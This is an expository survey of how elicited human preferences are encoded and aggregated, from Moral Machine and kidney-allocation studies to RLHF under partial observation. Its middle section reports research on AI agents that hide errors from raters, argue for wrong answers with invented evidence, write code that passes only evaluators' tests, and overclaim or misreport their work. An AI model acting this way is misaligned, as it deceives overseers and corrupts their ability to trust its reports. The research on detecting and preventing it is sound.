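The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018). Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine features: whether the victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

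The scenarios never varied much of what could matter in a real crash. Every death was certain, the car identified everyone correctly, and nobody was related to the visitor. The car also had only two options. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, points out that a real car might be able to warn pedestrians or use an emergency brake.

According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, each visitor got 13 dilemmas and had to choose which group to spare in each. Visitors who thought the car should ignore age couldn't express this. Suppose 80% of visitors want equal treatment, and 70% of them spare the younger group when they have to pick. If the other 20% always favour the young, the younger group survives in 76% of answers. The total would be the same if 76% of visitors always favoured the young and 24% the old.

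In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat the two sides equally. People overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status. This suggests that the original format, which lacked that option, produced much of the apparent support for unequal treatment.

There is still a case for forcing a choice. A car that can't stop will hit somebody, so "treat people equally" has to become a rule, such as staying in lane or choosing at random. Equality also has more than one meaning. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports that about 90% of participants in a driving simulation spared a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% spared an adult over an elderly person. It distinguishes equal *treatment*, which forbids using age, from equal *consideration* of everyone's well-being, which allows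 it because a child has more life left to enjoy. Some participants may therefore have spared the child because they understood equality as equal consideration.

Researchers disagree about what such answers are for. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* treats them as a first step towards a model that can make these decisions ethically. *How does the method change what we measure?* says that dilemma studies are not meant as a blueprint for cars, but can show where moral intuitions conflict with theories and regulations. Age is an example, because a German government commission ruled out decisions based on personal features such as age and sex.

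### From answers to an automated vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision procedure from about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons made by 1.3 million people.

1. They described each possible outcome by a feature vector *x*, which recorded facts such as how many people of each type would die.
2. For each voter *i*, they estimated weights βᵢ that best explained the voter's choices, assuming that the voter scores an outcome by the weighted sum βᵢ · *x* plus random noise.
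3. They averaged all the voters' weights into a single vector β.
4. In a new dilemma, the system chooses the outcome with the highest β · *x*.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once the weights are averaged in this way, every rule in a large family of voting rules that includes the Borda count picks the same outcome. The outcome therefore depends on the list of features and the averaging, not on which of those rules is used. A consideration outside the list has no weight, so it can't affect any decision.

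Feffer and his co-authors find that averaging also leads to a minority getting its way less often than its share of the population would suggest. They consider a majority and a minority, and assume that members of each group share the same preferences and that the survey measures those preferences perfectly.

Suppose 70% of people care only about one feature and 30% care only about another, so the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the differences between outcomes point equally often in every direction, choosing by these averages gives the minority its preferred outcome in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. This share falls to about 13% if the angle between the two groups' weight vectors grows from 90 to 150 degrees, and to zero if the groups want exact opposites.

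The majority could do even better by pretending to dislike the minority's feature, which could cancel the minority's influence on the average. This outcome is stable only if the majority is large enough and the two groups' true preferences are similar enough. Drawing one person's weights at random would give each group influence in proportion to its size, but people may not want a stranger's values to decide.

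### Who should get the kidney?

Kidney allocation is a more realistic test because hospitals do have to choose between patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Their first study described each patient by decades of life gained, number of child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis and serious crimes committed. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours of work possible after the transplant, and obesity.

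They estimated a set of weights for each participant with a Bradley–Terry model. If *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the two patients' values on attribute *j*, then

log(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = β₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + βₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ).

In this model, only the differences between the patients matter, and each attribute contributes separately. Also including the patients' absolute values did not improve the fit.

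Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a new order each time. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

In the second study, people gave their more common answer over 99% of the time when the repeated pair was easy, but 86% to 88% of the time when it was controversial. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when they had to confirm a choice in a window, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

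People changed their answers most when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes the weights harder to learn, because close cases reveal the most about how someone trades one attribute against another.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. They find this small difference surprising, but error in the fitted models helps to explain it. Sixty answers are too few to identify a person's rule, so even models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed with each other only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so they contained less of this error.

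A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, with each patient described by eight attributes. On average, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The 20% figure is higher than it may look, because someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would depart from their more common answer only 34% of the time on average.

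These changes affect how well a model can predict people. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone whose answer to the same question changes from day to day.

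Other participants gradually relied on fewer attributes. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system should arguably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not reveal which it was.

### How people combine the attributes

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they reason in such cases. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

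The importance of one attribute could also depend on another. Two interviewees thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Some interviewees used points, while others based their decision on a single attribute, sometimes after deciding that the rest cancelled out. Four interviewees changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their reasons.

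Weighted sums can't represent these rules exactly, but they can predict choices almost as well as models that do. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replaced the straight line for each attribute with a curve, which could itself depend on one other attribute. They tested this on the data from Boerstler's two studies:

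| Data | Weighted sum (logistic model) | Curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| First kidney study | 90% | 90% |
| Second kidney study | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated people with known rules | 85% | 89% |

For one real participant, the flexible model suggested that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum missed this but was almost as accurate, at 76% compared with 78% for the flexible model.

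Suppose someone gives one point to any patient with dependents, and patients can have zero, one or two. A weighted sum differs from this rule mainly in separating one dependent from two. If all combinations are equally common, only two in nine comparisons put one dependent against two, and other attributes will often decide those, so the difference in accuracy is small. High accuracy on random pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model captures how the person reasons. The error could matter much more in a hospital where nearly every patient has dependents.

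### When a listed attribute stands for a missing one

Almost all the interviewees named age as one of the first things to consider, but the patient profiles they then judged didn't include it. Many used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. One interviewee said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then ended up using them as a sign of quality of life. Another chose a patient with ten years to gain by imagining that the patient's child would be a young adult by the end of that time, though the profile gave the number of dependents but not their ages.

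Interviewees valued waiting time as a sign of urgency, as a measure of how long someone had suffered, or because they thought it fair to serve people in order. A single weight for waiting time combines these reasons.

A calculation with two features shows how this biases the weight. Suppose a respondent's true score for a patient is

0.1 × years waiting + 0.6 × urgency,

where urgency runs from 0 to 5. The survey lists only waiting time, and respondents assume that each extra year of waiting means half a step more urgency. They then judge patients by

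0.1 × years waiting + 0.6 × 0.5 × years waiting = 0.4 × years waiting.

The estimated weight on waiting is 0.4, four times its true value. In general, the estimate approaches β₁ + β₂ρ, where β₁ is the true weight of the listed feature, β₂ is the true weight of the omitted feature, and ρ is the expected change in the omitted feature for each unit of the listed one.

Suppose patient A has waited five years and has an urgency of 1, while patient B has waited two years and has an urgency of 4. A's true score is 1.1 and B's is 2.6, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 18% of respondents who know waiting time and urgency would choose A. With the learned weight, A leads by 1.2 and the model predicts that 77% would choose A.

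More respondents would not correct this. If every question compares two patients whose waiting times differ by three years, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.08 after 100 answers and 0.0008 after a million. The estimate gets closer to 0.4, not to 0.1. Respondents who give waiting a weight of 0.4 and don't care about urgency would produce the same answers, so no analysis of these answers could separate the two populations.

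Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because respondents can still infer things the profile omits. In the study of 404 people, the researchers drew the attributes of most patients independently, which only stops one *listed* attribute from standing in for another.

The learned weight of 0.4 is right for a hospital that also knows only waiting times, if longer waits mean greater urgency to the extent that respondents assumed. But suppose the hospital treats urgent patients sooner, so that each extra year of waiting goes with a tenth of a step *less* urgency. The right weight is then 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04, a tenth of the learned weight.

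### Caring about how the decision is made

People may also care about how the decision is made, which isn't an attribute of any patient, so a choice between patient A and patient B doesn't record it. Of the 20 interviewees, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with considerable human oversight. One feared a loss of empathy, while another welcomed a computer's decision because following it would bring less guilt.

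*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) provides a way to state the problem exactly. It defines a decision as a triple (*x*, *f*, *y*), in which a rule *f* takes a profile *x* and produces an outcome *y*. An *axiom* is a requirement that some decisions satisfy and others violate. One example contrasts "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal" with "the rule must be Pareto-efficient". A rule that isn't efficient in general can still pick an optimal outcome for a particular profile, and that decision satisfies the first requirement but not the second.

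The same distinction applies to allocating kidneys. Suppose the profile records which of two patients needs a kidney more urgently. One person demands that the more urgent patient get the kidney, while another demands a rule that would pick the more urgent patient in every case.

| Rule | More urgent patient | Who gets the kidney | Demand on the outcome | Demand on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
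| Always choose A | A | A | met | violated |
| Always choose A | B | A | violated | violated |
| Choose by urgency | A | A | met | met |
| Choose by urgency | B | B | met | met |

If a survey asks these two people who should get the kidney, both will name A when A is more urgent and B when B is. Their answers give the same profile–outcome pairs, even if the survey covers every possible profile. Abramowitz and Mattei call such demands *extensionally equivalent*. The two people disagree only about the first row, where a bad rule happens to pick the right patient. To find the disagreement, the survey would have to include which rule produced the outcome.

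In the Moral Machine, the wish for equal treatment can be a demand about how the car chooses. Someone may want the car to choose without using age, but a single decision to spare the younger group doesn't show whether the car used age.

Even this model leaves out some of the interviewees' concerns. It treats a rule as a function from profiles to outcomes, so a doctor who explains each decision and a computer that explains nothing count as the same rule if they always choose the same patient. The model can distinguish them only if profiles or outcomes also include who decided and what explanation the patients received.

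### The case for a short list

A fixed list of features makes answers comparable because everyone judges the same facts. Researchers can change one attribute at a time to see its effect. They can also present the same case again in a different order, which is how they discovered that people's answers change. They still need choices as well as explanations because many people said in interviews that weighing the attributes matched how they thought, but could give only relative weights, not precise ones. If participants supplied their own features, their answers would be harder to combine.

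Short profiles also protect privacy, since a system that uses five facts about a patient doesn't need a full medical and personal history. Some omissions are deliberate. Almost all the interviewees said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. Leaving these out prevents the system from using them directly, but respondents may still guess them from the attributes that remain. One interviewee, for example, advised caution about obesity because it can reflect a patient's social and economic circumstances.

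Simple features also make it easier to work out who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone values options by a weighted sum of the same features. It summarises an AI system by its *impact*, a vector of how much more of each feature the system's choices deliver, on average, than random choices would.

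Suppose a system gives kidneys to patients who, on average, gain 1.5 more years of life than randomly chosen patients but have waited 0.2 years less. Someone who weights each year of life at 0.1 and each year of waiting at 0.4 values this at 0.15 − 0.08 = +0.07. Someone with the same weight on years of life but a weight of 1 on waiting values it at 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. The two average differences, 1.5 and −0.2, are enough to calculate this value for any number of people, whatever their weights.

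Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the entries in the impact vector, so finding the system with the highest total welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem. A planner can also limit how much any person or group loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to turn such limits into instructions for training the system, and illustrate the results with human preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The limits cover only losses that the features can express. If the feature list omits urgency, the impact vector has no entry for it, and a system could keep within every limit while repeatedly passing over the patients who most urgently need a kidney.

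## What does an AI system learn when raters see only part of its behaviour?

Researchers decide what a patient profile leaves out, but when an AI agent reports on its own work, its behaviour helps determine what the report leaves out. The alternative here is the agent's full course of action, including every file it opened, every command it ran and every error it met. The encoding is whatever reaches the rater, such as a final answer, a log or a summary. Two courses of action with the same log get the same ratings, just as two states of the world with the same description produce the same votes. Training makes this problem worse because it selects for behaviour that raters score highly, and an agent can score highly by leaving a log that looks better than its actual behaviour.

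### What raters believe about the part they can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model RLHF with raters who have a limited view:

1. The agent carries out a course of action *s*, whose true value to the rater is *G*(*s*).
2. The rater sees only a log *o*.
3. The rater gives each course of action that could lie behind the log a probability *B*(*s* | *o*).
4. The rater values the log at the average of *G* under those probabilities, and chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
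5. Developers fit the reward model as if the rater had seen everything, so each course of action gets the value that its log has for the rater.

This is generous to raters, who know what they want and calculate averages correctly. They lack only information.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package. Stopping after the driver is worth 1. A successful second installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also switch off error messages before trying the second package, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. We can set the value of a hidden failure at −5 because users dislike hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. We use "suspicion" to mean the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure in that case.

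| What the agent does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, a rater with 50% suspicion values a silent log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Raters give an agent that hides errors 11 half the time and −2 the other half, so it appears to be worth 4.5. Its true value is 3, less than the 3.5 it would achieve by reporting errors, but training favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where raters score the agent higher than the best policy and also overestimate it more. With these payoffs, hiding errors looks better than reporting them as long as the rater's suspicion is below five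 sixths.

In the second case, the agent should stop after the driver, because the second installation fails nine times in ten. But the rater interprets silence as a probable hidden failure, so training favours attempting the installation with full error messages. This loses 3.5 on average and mainly shows that the agent is hiding nothing. The paper calls it *overjustification*, and compares it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

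A more trusting rater would not solve the second problem. If the installation fails, hiding errors leaves the same log as stopping, and if it succeeds, the log shows a success. Hiding errors therefore looks better on average than stopping, however suspicious the rater is, so training does not lead to the right policy.

The policy that looks best to raters must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both if it is worse than the truly best policy but looks better. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. A policy that is worse than the best one but looks better must therefore be overestimated more on average, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimated less, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same log.

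A policy's apparent value would equal its true value if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves in general and reasoned perfectly. They could then judge the policy without reading any logs, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Values that feedback leaves open

Developers could instead look for values of *G* that explain the ratings given what raters thought had happened. But several sets of values may explain the ratings equally well.

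In the installation example, a successful second installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If raters think the two cases equally likely, we can add 10 to the value of a success with error messages off and subtract 10 from the value of a success with them on. The log is still worth 11 on average, so raters would make the same choices. With a 50% chance of success, an agent that learned the altered values would expect (21 − 5)/2 = 8 from switching off error messages and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 from leaving them on. It would hide its failures even though the developers had modelled the raters correctly.

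Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines *G* up to a constant and a set of changes to *G*, which they call the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to this set if it averages to zero under the raters' beliefs for every log and if changing the rewards for individual steps could produce it. The second condition sometimes rules out every change. In another example, the agent may have stopped or succeeded quietly when a log is silent. Feedback on clearer logs determines the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average for the silent log.

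They tested this with a simulated rater in four settings where standard RLHF learned a wrong policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs exactly found the right policy in three of them, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback was consistent with more than one answer. Real raters' beliefs differ from person to person and are hard to specify. When the feedback is unambiguous, however, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values.

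*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler step for cases where the rater understands everything in the log at least as well as the model does. Developers train the reward model only on what the rater saw. Training it on the full record would pair hidden errors with high ratings, which could teach it that hidden errors are acceptable. In theory, a reward model trained on the raters' view could then judge full records correctly.

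### When approval rises and correctness does not

A time limit can restrict what raters see even when nothing is hidden from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. For each task, people judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which were which.

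For the questions, the training signal came from either human ratings of similar arguments or general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, it was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the evaluators' habit of writing a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
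| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the code often passed. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

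Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning in itself doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The evidence for programs is narrower than the evidence for questions because it rests on ten evaluators and a simulated training signal.

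### What current agents leave out of their reports

Studies from 2026 test much stronger models on longer tasks, but they measure how accurately agents report their work, not how training on ratings changes them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and the researchers asked the agent to say how it had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

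By this lenient standard, agents covered every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. Agents claimed full coverage in 53% of the incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27% and admitted it in 20%. The first two groups of reviews were misleading, and their combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

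An agent can also do real work but report a result it did not achieve. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. Overstated success accounts for 235 of the claims in that study, or 69.3%.

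Omissions remain even when the work succeeds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks, and had a language model answer them from different records:

| What the reader sees | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
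| The full record of the agent's work | 92.7% |

In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final repair, readers of the reports answered only 57% of the questions about the final stage correctly, compared with 92% for readers of the full record. In one task, an agent had noticed that some users who changed their password would get a server error on their other devices, but its reports didn't convey this. Not every omission matters to a supervisor, but the gap was still 36 percentage points among questions that two language models both judged relevant to supervision.

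The studies show that a rater who judges current agents by their reports alone would often be judging something different from what the agents did. But we can't conclude from them that human ratings caused the misreporting. Smyth and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning can favour apparent success over honesty, but they don't test that explanation. People also didn't rate the reports, so we don't know how much approval a false claim would have gained.

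### Showing raters more

The same results are somewhat encouraging, because much of the missing information can be recovered. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents their questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. Rewriting the reports with access to the full record improved readers' accuracy by about eight points without making the reports longer. Tools can also check some claims mechanically. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the record of files the agent had opened, without relying on a model's judgement. Developers could show raters this measurement beside the report.

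The kind of information added to a report matters more than the amount. Many gaps concerned events that the reports mentioned without enough detail, and adding another bare mention didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy was 19 points higher when evidence was added instead of a mention, though the test favoured evidence because the researchers chose it while looking at the reference answers. The terminal display was about four times as long as the reports, and a person might not read it all. An AI assistant could read it for them, as the language models in the study did, but the rater would then depend on the assistant's description and may not think to ask about a failure they never learned of.

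A tool that detects deception deliberately trained into a model may miss deception that arises in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. Such a detector separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the model from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF experiment.

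Another possibility is to collect ratings in hindsight, when more of the outcome is visible. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this on the grounds that people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about future ones, and so harder to influence.

### Which options did the person have in mind?

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. The options are explicit when a rater compares two answers, but a system that learns from what people do has to guess what else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

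Suppose her preferred pack is worth 1 more to her than the other, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares about packaging and 50% that she cares about quantity. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she would buy the flashy pack 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. One purchase of the flashy pack raises the robot's estimate that she cares about packaging from 50% to 73%, and five raise it above 99%. If she never noticed the dull pack, the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

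Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that learn from a person's choice of route across a grid with patches of lava. They measured how much true reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong list of routes, compared with a robot that had the right list. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed:

| Was the best route among the person's options? | The robot's list | Average loss |
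|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No, only on the robot's list | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No, only on the robot's list | Does both | 2.06 |

A few very bad cases account for most of the last figure. Suppose a person must choose between two bad routes and takes the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes long routes through lava, when the person actually dislikes them.

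The error is harmless on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each mistake is as likely as its reverse. Suppose the true list is *X* and the robot assumes *Y*, which leads to a loss of 0.3. In the reverse case, the true list is *Y* and the robot assumes *X*. The person's choice is the same, so the two robots' conclusions swap places, and the mistake leads to a gain of 0.3 by luck. This is why the first two losses in the table cancel exactly. This result doesn't apply to the peanut case, because the shopper would have chosen differently if she had seen the whole shelf. The simulations suggest giving the robot a long list rather than a short one, because a long list is less likely to leave out something the person considered.

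### Advisers that misread the menu

AI systems also select options for people, and in that case the system may be the one choosing from the wrong list. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an adviser that receives a menu *S*, interprets it as a possibly different menu *I*(*S*), and recommends the item in *I*(*S*) that it ranks highest. Someone might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and get one from a political science journal, because the adviser interprets "economics" more broadly than they do. The person sees only the recommendations and wants to know whether the adviser's ranking matches their own.

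The model's main assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that if one menu contains another, the adviser's interpretation of the larger menu contains its interpretation of the smaller one. If the adviser recommends *b* from one menu and *a* from a larger menu that contains the first, it must have considered *b* both times, so it ranks *a* above *b*. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits the model exactly when these revealed comparisons don't form a cycle.

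Many rankings may fit the same recommendations. An adviser that recommends *a* from every menu reveals nothing about its ranking, because it may rank *a* first or may never consider anything else. Every recommendation an adviser makes could suit a person whose ranking is quite different from the adviser's.

Recommendations reveal the full ranking if the adviser also interprets one menu as part of another only when it is. The adviser can then go wrong only by mixing up the items' names. Suppose it ranks three hotels *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, but takes *x* for *y*, *y* for *z* and *z* for *x*. Offered *x* and *y*, it considers *y* and *z* and recommends *y*. A traveller with the same ranking would choose *x* and think the adviser disagreed. Asking about one hotel at a time exposes the mix-up, because the adviser recommends *y* when the menu contains only *x*.

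These results assume we know what the adviser would recommend from every possible menu, and ten options allow 1,023 menus. Monotonicity also rules out an ordinary mistake, in which an adviser recommends the dull pack of peanuts when it is the only one but overlooks it beside the flashy pack. Kops and Tsakas show that without monotonicity, if an adviser always recommends something on the menu but may ignore the rest, we can learn nothing about its ranking from its recommendations, because it may have considered only the item it recommended. To learn what it prefers, we would also need to know which options it had considered.

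## Which ways of presenting options and asking questions lose less?

By asking about one hotel at a time, a traveller can find out that an adviser mixes up the hotels' names. Organisers of votes and surveys can similarly test a description by changing it and seeing whether people's answers change. They can also give people more information, let them add options, or ask for reasons instead of choices, and each remedy addresses a different loss.

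| Remedy | Loss it addresses | What it can't fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in several frames | Answers that depend on wording or order | Facts missing from every frame | Larger samples, and sometimes no clear result |
| Paying for predictions | Facts people could learn but don't | Facts nobody can find out | Payments that may have to be very large |
| Deliberation | Facts and arguments people haven't met | Options missing from the list | Participants' time |
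| Statements written by a model | Options missing from the list | The model's own errors | Model calls and human checking |
| Asking for values and reasons | Different reasons behind the same choice | Disagreement about what a value requires | Long interviews and their interpretation |

These are in addition to the fixes available within AI training, such as weighting near-duplicate answers, balancing the comparison data and giving raters better tools.

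### Asking the same question in several ways

The simplest way to test whether a frame changes people's answers is to assign them at random to different frames, as the Pennsylvania pollsters did with three ballot texts. Deciding what to do when the answers differ is harder.

The share of people who choose an option, averaged over two frames, is above one half exactly when more people would choose it in both frames than would reject it in both. Averaging therefore lets the people whose answers don't depend on the wording decide the result, and counts everyone else as half a vote each way.

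Averaging the results from two frames is fair if the frames push people equally hard in opposite directions, but we can't tell from the answers whether they do. Suppose 70% say "yes" in one frame and 44% in the other. True support could be 57%, with each frame shifting the result by 13 points. It could also be 50%, with one frame adding 20 points and the other subtracting 6. Surveying more people would not settle which is right.

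The average also depends on which frames the organiser includes. In the Pennsylvania poll, the two official texts got 64% and 45%, for an average of 54.5%. Adding the pollsters' everyday version, at 37%, lowers the average to 48.7% and reverses the result. Averaging was the wrong approach here anyway, because the November text left out a number that the April text gave. It makes more sense to drop a text that omits a relevant fact than to include it in the average.

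When the frames state the same facts, organisers can report each result separately and declare a winner only if the same option wins in every frame. Surgery passes this test, with 82% in one frame and 56% in the other, but the sure programme in the disease problem fails it, with 72% and 22%. Averaging the sure programme's results would give 47%, which would look like a narrow majority for the gamble and hide the fact that the winner depended on the wording. However, this rule may produce no winner, which usually favours the status quo.

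Testing for a difference also takes more people than measuring an average. When responses are split almost evenly, an organiser needs about 1,600 people per frame for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap.

Randomising the order of options is easier to justify than randomising their wording, because an organiser can give each option every position equally often but can't list every possible wording. In the example of the five approval voters, the best option seen so far made later ones look worse. When everyone saw *a* first, it won by 5 approvals to 3. If each voter gets a random order instead, *b* leads on average, by 4 approvals to 3.5.

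In general, a voter in that model approves their *k*-th favourite acceptable option with probability 1/*k*, since it has to appear before all *k* − 1 better ones. Random order takes control away from the organiser, but it doesn't recover the approvals people would have given without anchoring, which would have been tied at 5 to 5 because all five voters find both options acceptable.

Organisers can also vary the form of the answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) proposes that feedback on AI systems should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Sorting answers alphabetically, for example, would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about people's values. The paper suggests letting raters choose between formats such as comparisons, ratings and free text. That may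 help people express themselves, but it makes the effect of the format harder to measure, because those who choose ratings may hold different views from those who choose comparisons.

### Paying people to find out what they want

Varying the wording doesn't help people who have never looked into what an option would mean for them. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) designs payments that give people a reason to find out. Its main example is a company that wants to know how much consumers will value a new AI product once they are used to it.

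The starting point is a standard method in which each person states the most they would pay, the organiser draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the stated amount. People do best by answering honestly because their answer determines only whether they buy, not what they pay. But the method gives nobody a reason to spend a week testing a product that may be worth little to them.

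Partial information can produce worse results than no information. One of their examples is like a free demo of a product that is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half. The demo has two equally likely versions, and nobody knows which one is in circulation. One version works for everybody, and the other works only for people who would value the product.

A person should value the product at 2/3 if their demo works and at 0 if it fails. If the first version is in circulation, everyone reports 2/3. If the second version is in circulation, half report 2/3 and half report 0, for an average of 1/3. The true average is 1/2 in both cases, and people would have reported 1/2 without the demo. Everyone reasons correctly and answers honestly, but their errors are correlated, so they don't cancel out.

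Camara and colleagues add a bet in which people, before stating their own value, predict the average of what the others will state. The organiser pays them by a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average.

To see why this makes people study their own values, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good one is worth 2 to half the population and 0 to the other half, so its average value is 1. A mediocre one is worth 1 to half and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 0. If everybody else tests the product, you can find out which average to predict by testing it yourself, since the product is good if your value is 2 or 0 and mediocre if it is 1 or −1. A large enough reward for an accurate prediction makes the test worthwhile.

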